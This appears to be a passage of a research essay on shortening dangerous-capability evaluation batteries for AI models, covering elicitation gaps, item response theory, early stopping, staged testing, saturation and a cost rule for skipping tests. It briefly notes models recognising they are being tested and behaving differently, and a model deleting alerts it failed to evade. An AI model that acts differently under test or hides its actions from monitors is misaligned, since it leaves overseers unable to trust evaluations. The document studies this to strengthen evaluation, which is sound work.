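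NLC's proposed rule is to ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with activations of 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real sets of test images, the value varied by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester never knows when to stop. Subsumption is no use here because it compares adequate suites, and no suite is adequate for NLC.

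### Ability and measured score

Evaluators who test for the right threat can still miss a capability if they fail to bring it out. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little fine-tuning. An implication between evaluations is a claim about a model's abilities, which evaluators can only infer from its scores.

Suppose it is true that any model able to take over a network (H) can break into a single server at least as often (E). Let a(E) and a(H) be the success rates that a model would reach with the best possible elicitation, and let s(E) be the rate that evaluators measure on E. Leaving chance aside:

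a(H) ≤ a(E)

s(E) ≤ a(E)

Both a(H) and s(E) are at most a(E), but this doesn't settle which of them is larger. A model might be capable of 80% on E and 60% on H, yet score 10% on E because the evaluators gave it a bare prompt and no tools. To infer anything about H from the measured score, they need a limit g on how far that score falls short of a(E). Then:

a(H) ≤ s(E) + g

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to find such a limit, because further training or a new way of using the model could always raise the score. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside its proper place in memory, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several. Even without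 the extra attempts, g was at least 66 percentage points, so the 5% score would have given an evaluator no basis for ruling out a harder task.

GPT-4 Turbo is now far behind the best models. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models, trained to work as agents, might depend less on special software, although they were very unsure. But larger token budgets still raise leading models' scores, as AISI found on its cyber tasks. Pruning could make weak elicitation worse, because an evaluator who uses E to decide whether to run H wants E to use few resources, so they may put the least effort into the test that determines whether the others are skipped.

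Refusals can hide ability too. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals, while testing with them shows how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues reviewed published evaluations and found that companies rarely reported both and that outside testers mostly saw only the version with safeguards. Practice has since changed in at least some cases, as AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

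A label such as "without safeguards" isn't always reliable. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues note that the models still refused some requests. Such refusals can undermine inferences from one evaluation to another, because a model may refuse one and attempt the other. It could refuse to answer direct questions about a pathogen but help with a long laboratory task whose individual steps look harmless. Its low score on the questions would then be weak evidence that it can't help with the task.

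A low score is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is in a test, since it may behave differently elsewhere.

How thorough elicitation has to be depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart say, evaluators need to find only the things that attackers could get a model to do. Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose most of it if someone steals or publishes the model. The standard is higher for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. Fine-tuning on examples helps to reveal a known skill, such as exploiting familiar kinds of software flaw, but nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that people haven't discovered.

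### When the next model breaks the pattern

Evaluators estimate redundancy from existing models, but they prune a test battery to save work on the next model. Reduced test suites missed many failures in later software builds, even though most of a program usually stays the same from one build to the next. A developer training a new model can change the data, architecture and training method at once.

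Suppose two hacking tests have given every past model nearly the same score. An evaluator keeps one, drops the other and assumes that their scores will stay equal. The developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that would score over 60 on the dropped test. These invented scores show what could happen with the next model:

| Change in training | Score on the retained test | True score on the dropped test | Result |
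|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on tasks like the retained test | 75 | 50 | False alarm |
| Removal of material relevant to the retained test | 35 | 65 | Missed capability |
| New method that improves only the skill in the dropped test | 50 | 70 | Missed capability |

Developers who train towards a test usually want a higher score, but a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation lets them avoid stronger safeguards, so they may be tempted to train the score down. Even a developer acting in good faith might remove dangerous biology from the training data as a safety measure, check the result on the retained test and not notice that the model kept abilities that only the dropped test measures.

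The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, recommends keeping evaluations secure and maintaining them over time to make them harder for developers to game. This advice matters more after pruning, because a short battery is easier to train against than a long one. But keeping the tests secret doesn't address the risk that a new training method happens to improve one skill and not another.

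Evaluators could try to detect outdated correlations, for instance by running the full battery whenever a developer uses much more computing power. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms or improvements after training can produce dangerous capabilities without any increase in training compute. Evaluators could also treat an unusual pattern of scores on the retained tests as a warning, since BenchPress is unreliable for models with unusual strengths. They would still miss the third model in the table if its new skill left all its scores on those tests as expected.

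There is less evidence than one might expect that uneven progress has made a test battery's results misleading. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing many types of flaw, settings and programming languages to guard against uneven progress, but they describe no case of this happening. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, which suggests that progress is uneven, though chance probably accounts for part of this.

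Two other cases come close. In the first, a new method raised one of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 5% to 71% without changing the model. Anyone predicting from a table of earlier results would have relied on the 5%. The second concerns neuron coverage, which people had proposed as a sign of good tests but which became a worse sign once they aimed for it directly. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel and others, who found that deliberately increasing coverage can produce less natural inputs and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection.

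Neither case involves two dangerous-capability scores that rose together for years and then separated in a new model, so the worry currently rests more on reasoning than on examples. The shortage of examples isn't very reassuring, though, because evaluators can see two scores separate only if they run both tests on the new model.

### Full batteries are incomplete too

A defender of pruning can reply that the full battery also leaves out threats, underestimates abilities and has the same problem with new models. If nobody can show that forty evaluations are enough, it seems unfair to demand proof that thirty are as good.

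The reply is right that evaluators who drop ten evaluations don't give up a guarantee, because they never had one. It also answers the complaint that a pruned battery is incomplete. But the same argument would justify dropping any evaluation, including the only one on biology, so it can't show that a particular evaluation is safe to drop.

The two batteries are still not equal. If the evaluators run the remaining thirty exactly as before, the full battery would have detected everything the pruned one detects, and possibly more. Any detections lost through pruning would also be the most solid evidence that evaluations provide. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can show what a model is unable to do, but they accept that a success shows what it can do. That evidence holds however many threats the battery leaves out.

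The reply is more persuasive if evaluators spend the savings on something better. Suppose an evaluation costs $20,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a dangerous capability that the others miss. Replacing it would improve the battery if the same money, spent on better elicitation or an untested threat, had a 5% chance of revealing one. If the money left the testing budget instead, the battery would get weaker. Evaluators have to estimate both chances. Past correlations help with the 1%, but only if the new model resembles the old ones, and the 5% depends largely on expert judgement.

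Barnett and Thiergart instead conclude from incompleteness that developers shouldn't rely mainly on evaluations to ensure that a model is safe. They still see other uses for evaluations, such as informing policy and studying how capabilities develop. Pruning can interfere with the second use, because researchers who want to follow a capability over time need the same test on successive models. A gap of several generations is hard to fill later if the developer has withdrawn the old models.

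## Ways to shorten an evaluation battery

Evaluators can cut much of the work in a battery without permanently dropping any test. They can ask a model fewer of a benchmark's questions, repeat each task fewer times, or hold back expensive trials until cheaper tests suggest they are needed. Retiring an evaluation is a bigger step because it also ends the record of results across successive models.

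### Asking fewer questions

Item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, estimates how much each question reveals about the person answering it. In the two-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around b, and the better the question separates models just below b from models just above it.

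Evaluators first run the whole benchmark on many models and estimate a and b for every question. They can then test a new model adaptively. Software picks the question that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and picks again. The information in a question is a²P(1 − P). For a model with an ability of 1, three questions might compare like this:

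| Question | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and well matched | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Blunt and well matched | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Sharp but far too hard | 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The software would skip the very hard question because the model will almost certainly fail it, but a correct answer could be the first sign of a dangerous ability.

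Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the method on six safety benchmarks, with responses from 29 to 82 models. They scored safe responses instead of correct ones, so θ measures how safely a model responds. (On the biology part of WMDP, a correct answer counted as unsafe.) They estimated the questions' parameters from some of the models and used the chosen questions to rank ten others. The table shows how many questions adaptive selection needed before its ranking correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark, and how well the same number of random questions did:

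| Benchmark | All questions | Questions needed | Correlation with random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

Where adaptive selection reached the target, it cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.9%. On WMDP, the only one of the six benchmarks that tests a dangerous capability, random selection did almost as well, so choosing questions carefully accounted for little of the reduction. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. It was still at 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while about 560 random questions were enough to reach 0.90. This may be because the researchers had only 19 models from which to estimate two numbers for each of 11,435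 questions.

A correlation of 0.90 is also a loose standard for a safety decision. If a shortened test ranked the most dangerous of ten models fourth and kept the others in order, the correlation would still be 0.93. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the models has crossed a threshold.

Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets of questions that evaluators could reuse for every model. They first discarded questions on which the models' responses hardly varied. That is sensible for ranking existing models, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it would remove every task that no model has yet solved. Evaluators could instead choose the questions that are most informative at the threshold. But to estimate those questions' parameters, they need results from models near the threshold, and such models may not exist until the first dangerous one is built.

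Some benchmarks are hard to shorten. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, Ramprasath recovered the ranking of 91 models on a version of MMLU from 28 of its 565 questions, with a correlation of 0.96. On the bias test BBQ, the best selection of a fifth of the questions reached a correlation of only 0.65. Ramprasath attributes this to BBQ covering several unrelated kinds of bias, so that no small group of questions can represent the rest. A battery that mixes virology, hacking and deception could have the same problem.

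### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

AISI's tool optstop doesn't need earlier results from other models. The evaluator sets the planned number of tasks and repetitions and the precision required. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). It stops repeating a task once the interval for that task is narrow enough, and stops a whole group of tasks once the interval for the group's average is narrow enough. It also stops if more data no longer narrows the interval. Otherwise the evaluation runs as planned.

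Pilditch (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten repetitions. Pilditch completed all of the roughly 2,000 runs per setting and then worked out where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. AISI suggests that new users also start by having the tool report what it would have saved, before letting it stop any runs.

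The largest savings came from stopping before the model had tried every task. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 runs, so at least 58 of the 200 tasks never ran. The average was still accurate, but if a skipped task had been the only one covering some step of a threat pathway, nobody would have tested that step. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping tasks by step, but that reduces the savings.

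A greater worry is that an evaluator who stops early will miss rare successes. Suppose an evaluator wants an interval 5 percentage points wide and starts with no view about the success rate. By a simplified calculation for a single rate, the evaluator can stop after 68 straight failures. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of producing such a run. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The evaluator then needs 348 straight failures to stop, and the chance that this model produces them falls to about 3%.

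The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. The experiment used question sets and writing tasks with older models such as GPT-4o. A cyber exercise that costs hundreds of dollars a run might have only five repetitions planned, which leaves few to cut.

The precision needed for a threshold decision depends on how far the model's score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 60 and a model is scoring about 20, the evaluator can stop long before the estimate is precise to within 2.5 points, but that precision is not enough if the model is scoring 59. Pilditch also mentions rules that stop testing once the data favours one hypothesis over another, which would suit threshold decisions better than a fixed precision target.

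### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Staged testing skips the most resource-intensive evaluations unless a model's results on lighter ones call for them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparison with an earlier model is usually enough to show that a model behind the frontier is below a threshold. OpenAI also began its tests of GPT-6 Astra with lighter evaluations and ended with expert-led attacks.

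In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may omit trials with human participants for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Later that month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses.

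Such comparisons can miss gradual gains. If evaluators accept each model that scores within three points of the one before, ten releases can raise the score by almost 30 points without triggering a closer look. Mythos 5.1, for example, was a modest improvement on Mythos 5. Evaluators could prevent this by comparing every new model with a fixed reference model that has been through the full trials.

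For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran only 38 of its most difficult software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Widespread failure would have allowed this, but the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR was unable to set a limit. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. This saved METR a lot of testing but made its evidence somewhat less independent.

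Evaluators who test in stages also need to set a trigger in advance, because otherwise each increase in a result can look like one more modest step. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model is below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher number would have put it above.

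### Retiring saturated evaluations

Saturation is common, even among new benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old.

A high score on a saturated dangerous-capability evaluation no longer helps evaluators judge how capable a leading model is, but a low score can still help them rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak one. If a model that should score 95 scores 60, the evaluators have probably set something up badly, or the model is refusing or holding back. A saturated evaluation that costs little may be worth keeping just to catch these problems.

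Retiring questions also affects weak models through the scale on which evaluators measure them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models answer it correctly. When the researchers instead required correct answers from the eight strongest, the estimated science ability of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, fell from 0.01 to −0.95, while stronger models' estimates changed less.

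Saturation is only one of Anthropic's reasons for skipping or discounting a test:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research tasks | Not run for Mythos 5.1 | Recent models beat the best human results on many of them |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | To be dropped from future cards | Scores may not show whether the designs would work |
| Simulated influence campaign | Run, but called inconclusive | Saturated, with simulated people as targets |

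The DNA test was far from saturated, since Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. But Anthropic doubts that the test's automatic grader can tell working designs from useless ones. Doubt about what a test measures is a better reason to drop it than a high correlation with another test.

Dropping the AI research tasks has made Anthropic's judgement harder to check. The company now relies on its staff's experience with the model, a general index of capability, and internal measures of how fast its research is moving, many of which it redacts. It acknowledges that it is less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated. One of its criteria is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly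 as much as 3. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Their dispute is hard to settle because the estimate is so close to the threshold and there are no tests that can still distinguish between models.

Even replacing a test with an updated version can change how models rank. Anthropic recently changed the software for its virology question set. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reverses their order. Anthropic considers these small differences unimportant, but it could detect them only because it had run both versions on the same models.

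Developers can also drop a test for worse reasons than saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that a missing score may reflect cost or positioning. Setting the rule for retiring tests before seeing the results can protect against this. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business software, had set triggers for a saturation review, and four of its seven suites met them. It still kept all the scores and weights for that release, because changing them after seeing the results would have spoiled the comparison.

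### An invented battery

Set cover is the obvious way to choose among whole evaluations. Imagine a battery for a six-step attack on a company: (1) find a flaw in a server, (2) exploit it, (3) gain administrator rights, (4) move to other machines, (5) avoid detection and (6) steal data. Each price below pays for ten runs:

| Evaluation | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw finding | $2,000 | 1 |
| Exploit writing | $4,000 | 2, 3 |
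| Network movement | $6,000 | 3, 4 |
| Stealth exercise | $5,000 | 4, 5 |
| Data theft | $3,000 | 6 |
| Full attack | $12,000 | 1 to 6 |

The whole battery costs $32,000. Without the full attack, the cheapest way to cover all six steps is to run every short test except network movement, which costs $14,000. The full attack alone covers them for $12,000, so set cover keeps it and deletes the other five tests.

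A model that is good at everything except exploiting flaws might succeed at step 1 in 90% of attempts, at step 2 in 2%, at steps 3 and 4 in 80% each, and at steps 5 and 6 in 90% each. In the full attack, it reaches step 5 in only 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.2%, of runs, so there is an 89% chance that it never reaches step 5 in ten runs. The evaluators will most likely see ten failures and learn nothing about its skill at hiding. But an attacker who buys a working exploit needs help only with steps 3 to 6, which the model completes 52% of the time.

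A coverage tool counts only the lines of code that a software test ran. Similarly, a long task, such as a full attack, covers only the steps that the agent reached, not every step its designers included, and nobody knows which steps those are until the run is over. The long task can therefore replace short tasks that test the same steps only when the agent completes it without taking a shortcut.

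The evaluators could run the full attack simulation first. If the model succeeds, they can skip the short tests and save $20,000. If it stalls at step 2, they can run the exploit-writing, stealth and data-theft tests for another $12,000, which covers steps 2 to 6 and still saves $8,000. Restarting the simulation at step 3 with an exploit supplied might work better, since that tests the later steps in the same realistic setting.

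The reverse order is cheaper if most models fail. The evaluators run the four short tests that cover every step, for $14,000, and add the full attack only for models that pass them all. If one model in four passes, the average cost is $17,000, compared with $21,000 for starting with the full attack when the other three stall at step 2. But this order works only if a model that fails a short test would also fail the full attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception because it deleted the alerts it had failed to avoid. A model that fails one short test also isn't safe if an attacker can get past that step without it.

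### A rule for skipping an evaluation

Set cover treats every step as equally important and every gap as equally bad. A better rule compares the cost of an evaluation with the cost of going without it. Evaluators should skip an evaluation only if

p × L < c

where p is the chance that skipping it makes them miss a threshold crossing, L is the cost of missing one, and c is the cost of running the evaluation.

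Take the stealth exercise, which costs $5,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, a 20% chance that the other tests would miss this, and a 50% chance that the stealth exercise would then reveal it. Multiplying these gives p = 0.5%. The decision then depends on when the evaluators are testing (the costs of a miss are invented):

| | Checkpoint during training | Final decision on release |
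|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss (L) | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Expected cost of skipping (p × L) | $500 | $2.5 million |
| Cost of running (c) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Decision | Skip | Run |

Missing a dangerous capability during training does little harm if the full battery catches it later, as it probably will, because the developer loses only some time for preparing safeguards. This assumes the developer isn't already using the model widely inside the company. The argument also fails for thresholds that require safeguards during development, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level.

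Before release, p would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to justify skipping a $5,000 test. No table of past results can support such a figure. If 84 models had taken both tests without exception, evaluators could rule out only exception rates above about 3.5%. Small errors in the estimate of L don't matter much, since the two sides of the comparison differ by a factor of 500.

The comparison is closer for evaluations that delay a release. If a trial takes an extra week and the developer values that week at $10 million, the developer should skip the trial under this rule, because $10 million is more than $2.5 million. The decision then depends on guesses about p and L, and on whose losses L includes. A developer that counts only its own losses will skip more trials than the people exposed to the harm would want, which is an argument for letting someone else set L.

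Each time evaluators skip an evaluation, they have to check again whether the others are still safe to skip, as with redundant software tests. For example, the exploit-writing and network-movement evaluations may each look safe to skip only while the other remains in the battery.

The rule can also shorten a battery that has no redundant tests, because an evaluation is worth little to a decision it can't change. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place, as they are for known weapons. For that decision, missing the crossing does almost no harm. But the tests for the next threshold up become more important, since the existing safeguards may not be strong enough for it.

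### Deletion, rotation and random audits

Evaluators can skip a test without deleting it. They could rotate several tests, running one on each new model in turn, or audit them by running each on a random share of models. The exploit, stealth and data-theft tests together cost $12,000 per model. Running one of the three on each model costs $4,000 on average, whether evaluators rotate the tests or choose one at random.

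Suppose a new training method gives one model, and all its successors, an ability that only the stealth exercise detects. If the evaluators have deleted the exercise, they never find out. With rotation, they find out within three models. With a random draw that gives each test a one-in-three chance of running on each model, there is a 30% chance that they still don't know after three. Rotation is quicker on average, but a developer can predict it, and could train against the next test or time a release to avoid it. A random draw made after training ends removes that opportunity.

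Both can come too late to catch the first model with the new ability, which may already be on sale. They suit checkpoints and models well behind the frontier, where the rule already favours skipping, but they don't make it safe to skip a test when making a final decision about a leading model.

Audits also provide evidence that developers would otherwise lose by pruning, because some models that failed the easy tests still take the hard ones. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers might run human trials outside their normal schedule to check whether the supposed bottlenecks are real. However, this evidence accumulates slowly. Ruling out an exception rate above 5% takes about 60 audits without an exception, which means about 180 models at one audit for every three. Anthropic released seven models between late May and early November 2026, so at that rate it would need more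 than a decade on its own. Developers could gather the evidence faster by pooling their results and by auditing older models and training checkpoints. They could also audit the models most likely to break the pattern, such as those with heavy training in one field, as long as they keep these audits separate from the random ones when estimating the exception rate.

If an audit finds an exception, the evaluators should restore the test and run it on every model for which they skipped it. They can do this only if they have kept the test in working order and the developer has kept the models. Rotation and audits therefore save the work of running a test, but evaluators still have to maintain it.
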